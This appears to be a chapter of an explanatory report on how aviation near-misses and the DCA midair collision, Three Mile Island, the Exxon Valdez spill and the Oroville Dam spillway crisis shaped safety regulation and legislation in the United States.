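| 8:44:53 | Nose passes the centreline | 2,300 feet away, at its top speed of 105 knots |
| 8:45:02 | Clear of the runway | 1,000 feet from the 777, at 49 knots |
| 8:45:23 | Continuing along the taxiway | Stops 500 feet from the crossing point |

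At 8:44:50 the Delta aircraft was gaining nearly five knots every second. If the controller had not intervened and it had kept accelerating at that rate, it would have reached the crossing point, by a rough estimate, 13 seconds later. The 777 needed 12 seconds to get clear, even though its crew had added power on seeing the red lights. The NTSB concluded that the alarm and the controller's prompt response had probably prevented an accident.

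Tower staff learned in training that the junction where the captain went wrong was a trouble spot, but pilots' charts did not mark it. Earlier charts had marked problem junctions in that area, but in 2011 pilots, the airport's operator and others agreed that better signs and taxiway angles had made the markings unnecessary. The junction returned to the charts in June 2023 because of the incident.

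### Fog at Austin

Three weeks later, on February 4, thick fog kept a controller at Austin, Texas, from seeing the runway. He cleared a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 carrying 128 people for takeoff, although a FedEx Boeing 767 carrying three was 3.9 miles away and about to land on the same runway. He expected the 737 to take off before the 767 arrived.

The NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Overflight* (2024) identifies several reasons for the close call between a 767 and a 737. When the 737's crew said they were ready, the controller assumed they were already waiting at the edge of the runway, but they were still 550 feet short of the holding line. The pilots then stopped on the runway for 19 seconds to run up the engines, a precaution against ice, without telling him they would need the time. FAA rules required two miles between the aircraft, but the 767 was 1.5 miles away when the 737 stopped.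 The tower had not trained its controllers in low-visibility work during the previous two years.

The FedEx pilots were uneasy and asked the controller to confirm that they could land, and he did. The first officer was worried about the 737 and had looked up from his instruments. At about 150 feet he saw one of its lights and then its outline, and he called for the captain to abandon the landing. The 767 sank to 31 feet before it began to climb. At that point it was 480 feet behind the 737 and lower than the top of its tail. It then passed over the 737, which was accelerating for take-off. At the closest point the two aircraft were 150 to 170 feet apart, less than the length of the 767. Neither crew could get instructions to climb or descend from their collision-warning device, because these devices do not issue them below 1,000 feet.

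The FAA put the Austin near-miss in the most serious category of incursion, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Proposes More Training, Tech After Southwest and FedEx Jets Near-Miss*. An alarm had helped a controller correct a crew's mistake at JFK, but Austin had no equipment for tracking aircraft on the ground. A crew had to correct the Austin controller's mistake, and managed it only because one pilot glimpsed a light in time. Ground-tracking equipment could have alerted the controller that the two aircraft were too close, according to the NTSB's *Air Traffic Control Issues, Lack of Safety Technology Led to Near-Collision*.

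### Orders, plans and equipment after 2023

The JFK event prompted the FAA to hold a day-long safety summit in March 2023, which ABC 17 News' *Distracted pilots led to near collision on JFK runway, NTSB says* describes as rare. The FAA also chartered an independent team to review air traffic control after ten runway incursions in the five months to February, including those at JFK and Austin. The NTSB investigated 15 incursions in 2023.

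In its November report, the review team stressed the value of equipment that tracks aircraft on the ground. It found that much of the FAA's equipment was ageing and that many components had very few spare parts. In 2021, 43 American airports had the kind of tracking system that sounded the alarm at JFK, and 20 of them also had the red warning lights. The FAA had almost stopped installing the newer of its two tracking systems because of the cost.

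During 2023 the agency therefore began work on three simpler tools for control towers:

- a display of aircraft and vehicles on the ground, for airports without a tracking system
- an alert when an arriving aircraft is lined up with the wrong runway
- a memory aid that alerts the controller when a runway is occupied or closed

All three tools inform controllers, who must then pass the warning on to pilots. In 2000 the NTSB, which can recommend rules but not impose them, asked the FAA to require a system that would warn pilots directly. In response, the FAA worked mainly on tower equipment and runway lights for more than two decades. The NTSB rated this response unacceptable in February 2024, and in May it replaced the old recommendation with three new ones: to develop a cockpit alert for traffic on or approaching a runway, to require it on newly certified airliners, and to require it on airliners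 already flying.

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of May 2024, Congress required airliners to carry cockpit voice recorders that keep the last 25 hours of sound instead of the last two. After the 2023 close calls, the 777 at JFK flew on to London and the Southwest jet to Cancún, so both recorded over the sound from the incidents. The NTSB had asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018, partly because of a near-miss in San Francisco in July 2017, when an airliner flew low over a taxiway. By April 2024 lost recordings had hampered at least 18 NTSB investigations. The FAA had proposed requiring the longer recorders only in new aircraft, but the Act covers existing airliners too.

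The act also renewed the FAA's authority for five years, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Overwhelmingly Approves FAA Reauthorization Act*. Such a law authorizes spending, but Congress usually has to provide the money in separate laws. In mid-2024, the main measures were at very different stages.

| Measure | Standing in mid-2024 |
|---|---|
| Warning about the JFK junction on pilots' charts | In use since June 2023 |
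| Ground display for more control towers | FAA project, begun in June 2023 |
| Memory aid for occupied runways | FAA project, with installation planned for 2025 to 2028 |
| Cockpit alerts of traffic on the runway | Recommended by the NTSB but not required |
| 25-hour voice recorders | Required by law: new aircraft from May 2025, existing ones by May 2030 |

Of these measures, the voice recorder is the clearest case of a near-miss leading to a binding rule. The act came almost seven years after the San Francisco flight. The rule will not directly prevent collisions, since a recorder only helps investigators afterwards, and the tools that could prevent them were still only planned.

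### The collision over the Potomac

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet from Wichita was approaching Reagan National Airport at night. The controller asked its crew to switch runways, which required them to circle over the Potomac River. An Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight was following a published helicopter route south along the river.

*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chair's account to Congress, describes the next few minutes. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although enough staff were on duty to divide the work. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor reception cut out the word "circling". The helicopter's instructor replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes a pilot responsible for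 keeping clear of an aircraft he or she can see. The jet was one of five airliners approaching from the south at the time, so the instructor may have been looking at the wrong one.

The controller agreed and turned to other traffic. He soon had 12 aircraft on his frequency. About 20 seconds before the collision, with an alarm sounding in the tower, he asked whether the helicopter crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button as he spoke, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said he could see the jet. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, half a mile from the airport, killing everyone on both.

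An alarm had sounded at JFK too, and the controller there stopped the take-off within five seconds. The Washington controller had about 20 seconds, but he had already handed responsibility for separation to the helicopter's pilots, who twice told him they could see the jet. Homendy told Congress that frequent use of visual separation leads controllers to expect it to work. That expectation made it harder for them to notice when it was failing, especially when they were busy.

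The pilots also lacked equipment that might have warned them. Most aircraft in busy airspace broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out, and a receiver called ADS-B In can show pilots those positions. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, reported for the Associated Press that the helicopter was not broadcasting because the Army had security concerns, although this was a training flight. The jet had no receiver. *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the NTSB believed one could have prevented the collision.

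### The close encounters before the collision

In March 2025 the NTSB reported that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

The larger number is about 13 encounters a day. It mainly measures how much traffic shared a small space, since many of these aircraft were probably following the rules and in no danger. The 85 closest encounters, about one every two weeks, are better evidence of risk, but even these did not necessarily count as near-misses. FAA guidance defines a near midair collision as an encounter in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other or a crew reports a hazard, so a helicopter could pass 1,400 feet from an airliner without meeting the definition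 if neither crew reported it.

None of these encounters had ended in a collision but, as with the early shuttle flights, that was only weak evidence of safety. Suppose that each of the 85 had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in a collision. The chance that all 85 would end safely is

0.99^85 ≈ 0.43

so a safe record over those three years would be unsurprising. At the same rate of close encounters, a collision would still be expected about once every four years. The figure of 1 in 100 is invented, but the record could not have ruled it out.

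The FAA already had the data needed to make this count. Homendy listed among the safety problems a lack of "proactive data sharing and analysis" by the FAA and the Army to identify the risk of a collision. The board found that the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach was a probable cause of the accident, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). AVweb reported that the board also blamed several organisations for failing to identify and deal with known risks. The failure therefore came after the data were recorded, when nobody with authority over the route used them as a reason to move it.

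### Why runways received attention and the helicopter route did not

The most convincing explanation is that a runway incursion is a single event, whereas the danger near Reagan National lay in a pattern of routine encounters. The incursions at JFK and Austin each involved two identifiable flights and a clear mistake. The FAA had a name for such events and a scale for grading them, the NTSB could send investigators, and ten in five months looked like a trend. The helicopter encounters happened every day, mostly under a procedure that the FAA allowed, and only someone who added them up could see how many there were. US airlines have similarly learned from near-misses mainly when they belonged to a recognised category.

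Publicity probably contributed too. Hundreds of passengers were on the aircraft at JFK and Austin, and reporters could describe what had almost happened to them. They could not do the same for encounters counted in a database until somebody published the count.

Divided authority is a less complete explanation. The FAA controls runways and their towers, but the helicopter traffic near Washington included military flights, and the FAA could not easily make the Army install new equipment. It did control the helicopter route and the instructions its controllers followed, and it changed both after the collision. In March 2025 it closed the section of the route beside the airport to most traffic. Funk reports that it also stopped controllers from relying only on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. These changes needed no new technology, so the lack of a remedy cannot explain the earlier inaction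 either.

The FAA had to notice the helicopter encounters before it could address them, but noticing them would not have guaranteed a remedy. It responded quickly to the runway events by holding meetings and starting projects, but it did not require the cockpit alerts that the NTSB had sought for more than 20 years. Had it noticed the helicopter encounters in 2023, it might have held another summit and left the route open.

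### The fight over the ROTOR and ALERT Acts

The NTSB adopted its findings on January 27, 2026, and blamed the collision on systemic failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, oversight and risk management (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). It issued 50 recommendations. The full report, nearly 400 pages long (Skores, *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC*), came out in February.

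By then Congress was divided over how to respond. The Senate had unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which was meant to put ADS-B In on more aircraft and limit when military aircraft could fly without broadcasting their position. The Pentagon endorsed the bill in December 2025 but withdrew its support in February, citing costs and "operational security risks", days before the bill failed in the House by one vote.

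In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10. It would require aircraft near busy airports to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's positions, and would give the military until 2031 to install collision-prevention technology, with exceptions for fighters, bombers, drones and other special aircraft. The NTSB had said an earlier version fell short of its recommendations, but it accepted that the amended bill would address them. The victims' families disagreed, arguing that some of the technology was not ready for sale, so airlines would ask for waivers and Congress would come under pressure to postpone the deadlines. Opponents in the Senate, led by Ted Cruz, said the bill still left loopholes for military aircraft.

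Pressure for a compromise grew in October 2026, when the Army released its own investigation. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reported that it found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management". On November 17 the leaders of the House and Senate transport committees announced an agreement in principle on civil aircraft. Any aircraft that must broadcast its position would also have to carry a receiver, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026). The pilots' union wants the receivers built into the cockpit, with visual and audible alerts, because it does not think portable devices are enough.

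The armed services committees were still negotiating the rules for military aircraft, which the agreement did not settle. Cruz expected Congress to pass a bill before the end of the year. Nearly 22 months after the collision, the FAA had made the changes it could make on its own, but the equipment that might have warned the jet's crew was still not required.

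## Accidents without deaths that the public could see: Three Mile Island and Exxon Valdez

Unlike the helicopter encounters near Reagan National Airport, an accident that people can follow on the news for days can attract wide attention even if nobody dies. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989 both dominated American politics for a time. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator and the industry changed their own practices, but Congress rejected the boldest proposals. After the oil spill, Congress passed a major law that it had failed to agree on for about 15 years.

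### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, an accident began in nearly the same way at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose reactor lid later corroded. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactors at both plants. On the evening of September 24, 1977, a false signal at Davis-Besse interrupted the supply of water to the steam generators. The reactor's cooling water warmed and expanded, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve. According to an account in the NRC's files, the valve received nine signals to open and close within 40 seconds, then stuck open. The NRC's precursor records list the cause as a missing relay in the valve's control circuit.

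The reactor was now losing water through the valve, but the gauge the operators trusted showed the level rising. It measured the water in the pressuriser, a tank near the top of the system, which was filling because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into it. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and stopped the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open, so they closed another valve behind it. The core was unharmed, partly because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan, the plant's shift supervisor that night, describes the start of the event as almost identical to that of Three Mile Island.

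In November 1977 Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, proposed that the company tell its customers not to stop the emergency pumps too soon. Bert Dunn, another engineer there, repeated the warning in February 1978, adding that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the core. Colleagues worried that leaving the pumps on might cause a different problem, and the question went to a manager who did not resolve it. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island later found that the company had still not sent its customers new instructions when the accident happened.

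In July 1979 the NRC's staff had to answer questions about press reports that B&W's analyses might have prevented the accident or made it much less serious, according to the memorandum *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*. The following April, the agency's *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980) cited the company for apparently not complying fully with a rule on defects, which required suppliers to have procedures for evaluating departures from specifications or informing the plants that had bought the equipment.

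Davis-Besse had reported the event to the NRC within two weeks, and Kelly and Dunn had identified both the mistake and a cheap remedy. But they could not send instructions to customers themselves, and the people who could did not treat the matter as urgent. A letter might not have prevented the later accident, since operators under pressure could still have trusted the gauge.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

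Early on March 28, 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, lost the water supply to its steam generators. Its relief valve opened and then failed to close. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators again saw a high water level and cut back the emergency cooling. This time the reactor had been running at almost full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half the core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and the accident did not kill or injure anyone.

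Public fear grew as the emergency continued for days. The company and officials contradicted each other about how much radiation had escaped. On March 30 Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of the plant to leave. About 140,000 people left the area, far more than his advice covered. Over the weekend, officials worried publicly that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, though they later concluded that it could not. Many Americans could already picture such a disaster because of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up that had opened 12 days before the accident.

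In polls cited by Kahn (2007) in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, 57% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants a month before the Three Mile Island accident, and 46% did a month after it. Opposition rose from 30% to 45%.

The presidential commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, put more of the blame on people and organisations than on equipment. The main reforms followed from that diagnosis:

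- **Training:** the NRC tightened its requirements for operators and for the design of control rooms.
- **Emergency planning:** new rules in 1980 required plans for protecting people around each plant.
- **Inspection:** the NRC expanded a recent programme that placed its own inspectors at plants, eventually at least two at each.
- **The industry's own institute:** in December 1979 the owners of nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance so that weak operators face pressure from the others.

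The institute was voluntary, but it lasted, and after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster it became the model for an international association of plant operators.

Congress was willing to pay for closer supervision but not to stop construction. The House voted 350 to 10 to spend another $5 million on training inspectors, and 217 to 161 to make the NRC report which reactors met certain safety rules. It rejected a six-month ban on new construction permits by 254 votes to 135. The ban would have been largely symbolic, because it would have affected eight plants at most and the NRC had already paused permits on its own.

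### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

Shortly after midnight on March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude oil. Neither the grounding nor the spill killed anyone, but the oil spread along hundreds of miles of coast and killed about a quarter of a million seabirds. Television crews could film blackened beaches and dying otters for weeks, whereas they had little to film at Three Mile Island because radiation is invisible.

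Coverage was heavy even for a spill of that size. Kahn counted New York Times articles that mentioned oil spills and adjusted for the amount of oil spilled in major accidents each year. From 1989 to 1991, the newspaper published about 308 more of these articles a year than the amount spilled would predict. Visible damage does not guarantee such attention. A chemical spill at Basel, Switzerland, killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine in 1986 but, as Kahn notes, received relatively little coverage.

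Congress had been trying since 1975 to pass a national law on who should pay for oil spills. One obstacle was disagreement over whether federal law should override the laws of states such as Alaska, California and Maine, which made spillers pay the whole cost of a clean-up. In 1986 Congress created a fund to pay for spills but did not authorise spending from it. According to the publisher's summary of *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997), public outrage over the visible damage ended the deadlock.

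The outrage influenced Congress. On November 8, 1989, the House voted 279 to 143 to let states keep their stricter laws, and it defeated three attempts to limit their authority. It was more divided over how heavily to punish spillers. It voted 213 to 207 to remove the cap on liability for spills caused by ordinary negligence, but reversed that decision the next day, 197 to 185. It then passed the whole bill 375 to 5. President George H. W. Bush signed the final version, the Oil Pollution Act, in August 1990, less than 17 months after the spill. The act made companies liable for clean-up costs and damages, generally up to a limit, and allowed states to demand more.

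The act also required double hulls. A second layer of steel can keep the oil in if a rock or another ship tears the outer one. The United States had proposed double bottoms for tankers in international talks in 1973 and again later that decade, but other shipping nations objected, and Congress left the requirement out of a 1978 tanker safety law. The 1990 act applied the double-hull requirement to newly ordered tankers almost at once. Existing single-hulled tankers had to leave service in stages between 1995 and 2010, though some with a double bottom or double sides could continue until 2015.

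In *Silver Linings*, Matejova uses the Exxon Valdez and two earlier oil spills, Torrey Canyon and Santa Barbara, to argue that such disasters expose failing institutions and change the direction of policy. She chose some of the most influential spills, so her cases show how a spill can change policy but not how often that happens.

### How Congress responded to five disasters

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) compares natural disasters with industrial accidents. Most of the sudden, visible events it studies changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, some trying to widen the debate and others to contain it. The result depended on the kind of event and on which groups were already active, and oil spills and nuclear accidents differed in both respects. The damage from the Exxon Valdez was visible, while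 the damage from Three Mile Island was intangible, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power had long since taken sides. Birkland argues that this is why the nuclear accident had less concrete results.

Attention in Congress also fades. Kahn found 52 mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings in 1979 and 1980, but only three in 1987 and 1988. New York Times coverage of the disasters he tracked fell to about zero within three years.

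Kahn mainly wanted to know whether disasters change how individual politicians vote. He used 380 environmental votes in the House between 1973 and 2002, selected by the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group. Fifteen of them came soon after one of five disasters and dealt with the same subject as that disaster. He compared each representative's votes on these with the same person's other environmental votes that year. This controls for lasting differences between members and for anything that affected all environmental votes in a given year.

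Representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side after a disaster. They were also 2.1 points more likely not to vote, compared with an average absence rate of 9.8%.

Kahn attributes this to environmentalists using the moment to propose stricter bills. If 240 of 435 members would support a moderate bill, a disaster might raise that number to 270, but a much tougher bill might get only 200 votes. Support would appear to fall from 55% to 46%, although nobody had become less favourable to regulation. Kahn could not measure strictness directly, so he looked at sponsors. Sponsors of the disaster bills took the environmental side in about 73% of their votes, compared with 57% for other sponsors, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Over a slightly shorter period, adjusting for the sponsor's voting record shrank the negative effect from 3.3 points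 to 0.7, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The average also hides large differences between events.

| Event | Immediate deaths | House vote on a related measure |
|---|---|---|
| Love Canal toxic waste dump, New York, 1978 | None | Superfund, to clean up toxic waste: passed 274–94 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | Six-month ban on new construction permits: rejected 135–254 |
| Bhopal gas leak, India, 1984 | More than 2,000 | Public reporting of toxic emissions: adopted 212–211 |
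| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | More than 30 | Full compensation by owners of nuclear plants: rejected 119–300 |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | None | Oil spill liability and clean-up fund: passed 375–5 |

Representatives were 15.1 points more likely than usual to take the environmental side on Love Canal measures and 27 points less likely on those that followed Chernobyl. The number of deaths evidently did not determine the response. Superfund had cost about $30 billion by 2000, while the emissions register that followed Bhopal had a budget of $6.6 million in 2004. Part of the reason is that the two deadly accidents happened abroad. The size of the task also mattered, because the United States had thousands of abandoned waste sites and no owner whom the government could order to clean them up.

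House members' responses to disasters also varied with their campaign funding. A representative who took no contributions from companies was 5.7 points more likely to take the environmental side after a disaster. Each additional 10 percentage points in the corporate share of contributions lowered that likelihood by 7.5 points, enough to cancel the effect.

With only 15 disaster votes, one unusual bill can change the results considerably. A bigger problem is that the League usually leaves out measures that nearly everyone supports, so the 15 include neither the 375–5 vote on the oil spill bill nor the 350–10 vote on nuclear inspectors. The study is therefore good evidence that disasters do not make politicians vote for whatever environmentalists propose, but it provides little evidence about whether disasters help a compromise to pass.

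### Public fear and a drafted remedy

Public fear put both accidents on the agenda, but it does not explain what Congress enacted. Opposition to new nuclear plants rose by 15 points after Three Mile Island, yet the House rejected a six-month pause on them. Legislators had argued over the same oil spill liability bill for 14 years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, so they knew its terms and opponents and had only to settle the disputed clauses. The delay is also evidence that a bill can sit in Congress indefinitely if the public is not paying attention.

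The two cases are not fully comparable. The NRC could rewrite its own rules after Three Mile Island, so Congress had less need to act, whereas only Congress could create a national system of liability for oil spills. Nuclear power also had determined supporters, including the Carter administration, which opposed the ban on permits. Despite these differences, a prepared bill helps legislators act while an accident is still in the news. The House passed its oil spill bill less than eight months after the Exxon Valdez spill, while newspapers were still covering it heavily. If legislators had first had to work out what to propose, they could easily have used up most of the three years before the coverage stopped.

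## The Oroville Dam spillway crisis of 2017 and dam safety reform

In February 2017 about 188,000 people in northern California had to leave their homes because a spillway at Oroville Dam seemed about to collapse. The spillway held, and nobody died. Within five months the state required emergency plans for most of its dams. Federal regulators, who had turned down a request to protect the same spillway in 2006, took almost five years to change their inspection rules.

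### From the first hole to the evacuation

The California Department of Water Resources (DWR) owns Oroville Dam, the tallest dam in the United States. The dam has two spillways for releasing water when the lake is high. The main one is a concrete chute with gates at the top. The emergency spillway, which had never been used before 2017, is a concrete wall 1,700 feet long with no gates, so water that rises above it pours onto a bare hillside.

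On the morning of February 7, operators were raising the flow down the main chute to 52,500 cubic feet per second. At about 10:10, two workers at a nearby siren heard what sounded like an explosion, according to the Independent Forensic Team (2018), six specialists who investigated the failure. Operators closed the gates and found a large hole where a section of the chute had been.

Rain was still filling the lake, so operators could not keep the gates shut. They reopened them the next afternoon and tested how much water the damaged chute could carry. Debris from the growing hole was blocking the river below, and rising water there threatened to flood the dam's power station. DWR's executives and operations staff wanted to protect the power station, even if that meant using the emergency spillway. Geologists and dam safety engineers, who had reviewed the old geological records, wanted to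 send more water down the damaged chute.

The operations staff prevailed. On February 9 managers chose to raise the flow slowly, and on the evening of February 10 they cut it from 65,000 to 55,000 cubic feet per second. The river at the power station was already falling by then, and several of the people involved were surprised to learn this later from the investigators. On the morning of February 11 the lake rose over the emergency spillway.

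By 3 p.m. on February 12, the water flowing over the wall was 1.6 feet deep. It gathered in channels on the hillside and began "headcutting". In this process, water falling over a step digs out the base, the face collapses and the step moves uphill. The Los Angeles Times reported that if the erosion had reached and undermined the wall, a "30-foot wall of water" could have rushed into the Feather River.

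Managers had assured the public for nearly a week that there was no immediate danger, according to the Associated Press (2017). At 3:44 p.m. the authorities ordered the evacuation. DWR was already opening the main gates, and by 7 p.m. the damaged chute was carrying 100,000 cubic feet per second, nearly twice the flow managers had chosen two days earlier. An hour later the lake had dropped below the top of the wall.

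On February 13 the state put 23,000 National Guard members on standby to help if the spillway failed, according to a later account by Cal OES, California's emergency services office. Residents could return the next afternoon, but a warning to be ready to leave again stayed in effect until March. By February 20 operators had lowered the lake by more than 50 feet from its peak.

### How water lifted the concrete

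The chute's floor was supposed to be at least 15 inches thick, but drainpipes beneath it stuck up into the concrete and left as little as 7 inches above them. Cracks appeared in the concrete along the pipes within a month of construction. Whenever water ran down the chute, some leaked through the cracks and collected underneath.

Fast water exerts a large pressure when something stops it. If a crack or a broken patch leaves an edge sticking up, the water that hits it slows down, and its speed turns into pressure that can spread under the slab. For water moving at an assumed 80 feet per second, the pressure equals that at the bottom of a column of water with a height of

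80² ÷ (2 × 32.2) ≈ 99 feet

or about 6,200 pounds on every square foot. If only a tenth of this reached the underside of the slab, it would push upwards with 620 pounds per square foot. A 15-inch slab weighs about 190 pounds per square foot, and four feet of water on top would add about 250. Steel anchors would have to resist the rest. At Oroville the anchors went only five feet into the ground, and some were in rock too weathered to grip them.

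The contract specified firmer ground, but DWR relaxed the requirement during construction, so parts of the chute rested on clay and crumbling rock. Once the first piece of concrete lifted, the water quickly washed this material away and broke up the surrounding slabs.

The same chute had carried about 160,000 cubic feet per second in 1997, three times the flow at which it failed in 2017. The investigators concluded that it had weakened since then, probably through some combination of corroded steel, failed patches and growing gaps beneath the slab. Its survival in 1997 was therefore poor evidence that it could withstand a smaller flow 20 years later.

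Investigators disagree about how the failure started, and the water destroyed the evidence at the starting point. In *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations to Improve Effectiveness*, Hendron, Pinto and colleagues (2018) thought it equally plausible that the slab first sank a few inches into a gap, exposing an edge to the flow. The forensic team considered this less likely because the failure was sudden and gravel in the ground would have kept any gap shallow. Both explanations depend on weaknesses that were not visible from the surface of the concrete.

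### Why inspectors did not see it coming

When operators first used the chute in 1969, large amounts of water came out of its drains. A DWR report that year called the flows "mystifying but probably not dangerous". Inspectors recorded the flows and the cracks for decades and came to treat both as normal, much as NASA did with eroded O-rings.

Inspectors often made their regular checks from a deck at the top of the chute, where they could see only its upper, flatter part. But the forensic team doubted that more frequent inspections would have helped, since inspectors already knew about the warning signs. A thorough comparison of the original design and construction records with the chute's later performance was needed, but the team found no sign that anyone had ever made one. Consultants reviewed the dam every five years, but they concentrated on what had changed since the previous review,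 and some of their reports repeated passages from earlier ones.

In 2014 a review team considered failures much like the two that began in 2017, but ruled them out, largely because it thought neither would release the lake. The NRC's precursor programme, by contrast, also counts events that stop well short of core damage. If a dam review counts only the final catastrophe, reviewers can dismiss the loss of a main spillway, even though that loss forces operators to rely on a backup.

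The forensic team criticised DWR for being overconfident and insular, and for relying too much on its regulators. The water agencies that pay for the dam's upkeep had also pressed DWR to control costs. Many staff believed that the best engineers of the 1960s had designed the project, but according to one person the team interviewed, the main spillway designer had come straight from a postgraduate course and had never worked on a spillway before.

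The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and California's Division of Safety of Dams both regulated the dam. The state division is part of DWR, so it was regulating its own parent agency. The team found no evidence that it had been lenient, but thought that DWR might have taken the division less seriously than it took FERC. Both regulators had too few staff for their workload and treated repairs to the chute as routine maintenance that needed no approval.

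The team also noted that spillway accidents seldom kill anyone, so the industry has under-reported them and underestimated the risk. The lack of deaths had made it harder to learn from earlier failures elsewhere.

### The request that FERC refused

DWR's advisers had agreed in 1963 to leave the hillside below the emergency spillway unprotected. Its designers expected to use the spillway about once in 800 years. At that rate, the chance of using it at least once in its first 49 years was only about 6%:

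1 − (799/800)^49 ≈ 0.06

The estimate presumably assumed that the main spillway would work. The February 2017 storm was major but not the largest in the dam's history, and water reached the emergency spillway because operators had limited the flow down the main spillway's broken chute.

In October 2005, as participants in the dam's federal relicensing, the Sierra Club and two river conservation groups, Friends of the River and the South Yuba River Citizens League, asked FERC to make DWR line the hillside with concrete. They warned that erosion could destroy the wall and threaten lives downstream, according to *Regulators rebuffed 2005 warning about Calif. dam's spillway* (Jacobs and Northey, 2017).

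DWR answered that the spillway stood on "solid bedrock that will not erode", as quoted in Water News Network's *State Said Emergency Spillway was ‘Safe and Solid’ After Challenge*. A 2005 internal memorandum had reached the same conclusion, although its attached drilling records showed deeply weathered rock. FERC received the memorandum and apparently did not notice the contradiction. In July 2006, a FERC engineer wrote that the spillway would perform as designed and could conceivably handle 350,000 cubic feet per second. He added that FERC's guidelines allowed an emergency spillway to suffer significant damage in a rare flood. In 2017, a flow of about 12,500 cubic feet per second, under 4% of his figure, caused the evacuation.

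A 2009 DWR study repeated the mistake by assuming that only three or four feet of soil could wash away, even though its own table listed weathered material as deep as 36.5 feet.

The groups had described the danger and proposed a remedy, and FERC had the power to require it. Jeffrey Mount of the Public Policy Institute of California suggested to Jacobs and Northey that the proposal was refused because lining the hillside would have been very expensive and the dam had come through the 1997 flood without major damage.

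### The laws that followed

California Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 92 on June 27, 2017, less than five months after the evacuation and more than six months before the forensic team reported. The bill's new duties were part of a package of legislation accompanying the state budget, which probably helped them pass quickly.

SB 92 requires the owners of most state-regulated dams to prepare an inundation map and an emergency action plan. The map shows which areas would flood if the dam or one of its critical structures, such as a spillway, failed. The plan, based on the map, sets out whom the owner must warn and what each agency will do. The state sorts dams into four classes by the harm a failure would cause. Cal OES's *Dam Safety Planning* gives the deadlines for plans.

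| Hazard class | Expected harm if the dam failed | Plan due by |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | Considerable loss of life, or flooding of an area with at least 1,000 people | January 1, 2018 |
| High | At least one death | January 1, 2019 |
| Significant | No deaths, but economic or environmental damage | January 1, 2021 |
| Low | No deaths and little damage beyond the owner's land | No plan required |

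Including spillways was important because the main dam at Oroville was never in danger. The Division of Safety of Dams approves the maps and Cal OES approves the plans. Owners must consult the police, fire and emergency services in every affected city and county, hold a notification exercise every year, and update the maps and plans at least every ten years.

The owners of the most dangerous dams had six months to comply, and the state held its workshop on the new requirements four weeks after that deadline. The legislature gave owners no money for maps. It did let some of them use older plans while they finished mapping their spillways, according to the law's text on FindLaw. Cal OES's guidance lists the deadlines but not how many owners met them. In November 2023, almost three years after the last deadline, the Division of Safety of Dams was still reminding owners of what the law required.

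AB 1270, passed in 2018, requires the state to inspect dams every year, or every two years if they are classified as low hazard. Under section 6102.5 of the California Water Code, inspectors must examine the spillway as well as the dam and review the available geological data. Such a review might have exposed the error about Oroville's bedrock. Owners must operate critical gates and outlets every year, and inspection reports are generally public.

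Both regulators also told owners to review other concrete spillways. The forensic team supported the reviews but warned against overlooking unlined emergency spillways, many of which had never carried water.

FERC issued its new rule in December 2021, and it took effect in April 2022. Independent consultants still examine larger or more hazardous dams every five years, but every second examination must now be a "comprehensive assessment" that reviews the original design and construction and analyses the risks. This is close to the review the forensic team said Oroville had never had. Because a dam needs a comprehensive assessment only every ten years, some may not have their first until the early 2030s.

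In April 2026 California's water commission approved further changes to the state's dam safety rules, mainly to clarify procedures for altering, repairing and removing dams, according to Water News Network's *California Water Commission Approves Updates to State Dam Safety Regulations* (2026). The changes also make the State Water Project, the DWR system that includes Oroville, pay for the division's labour.

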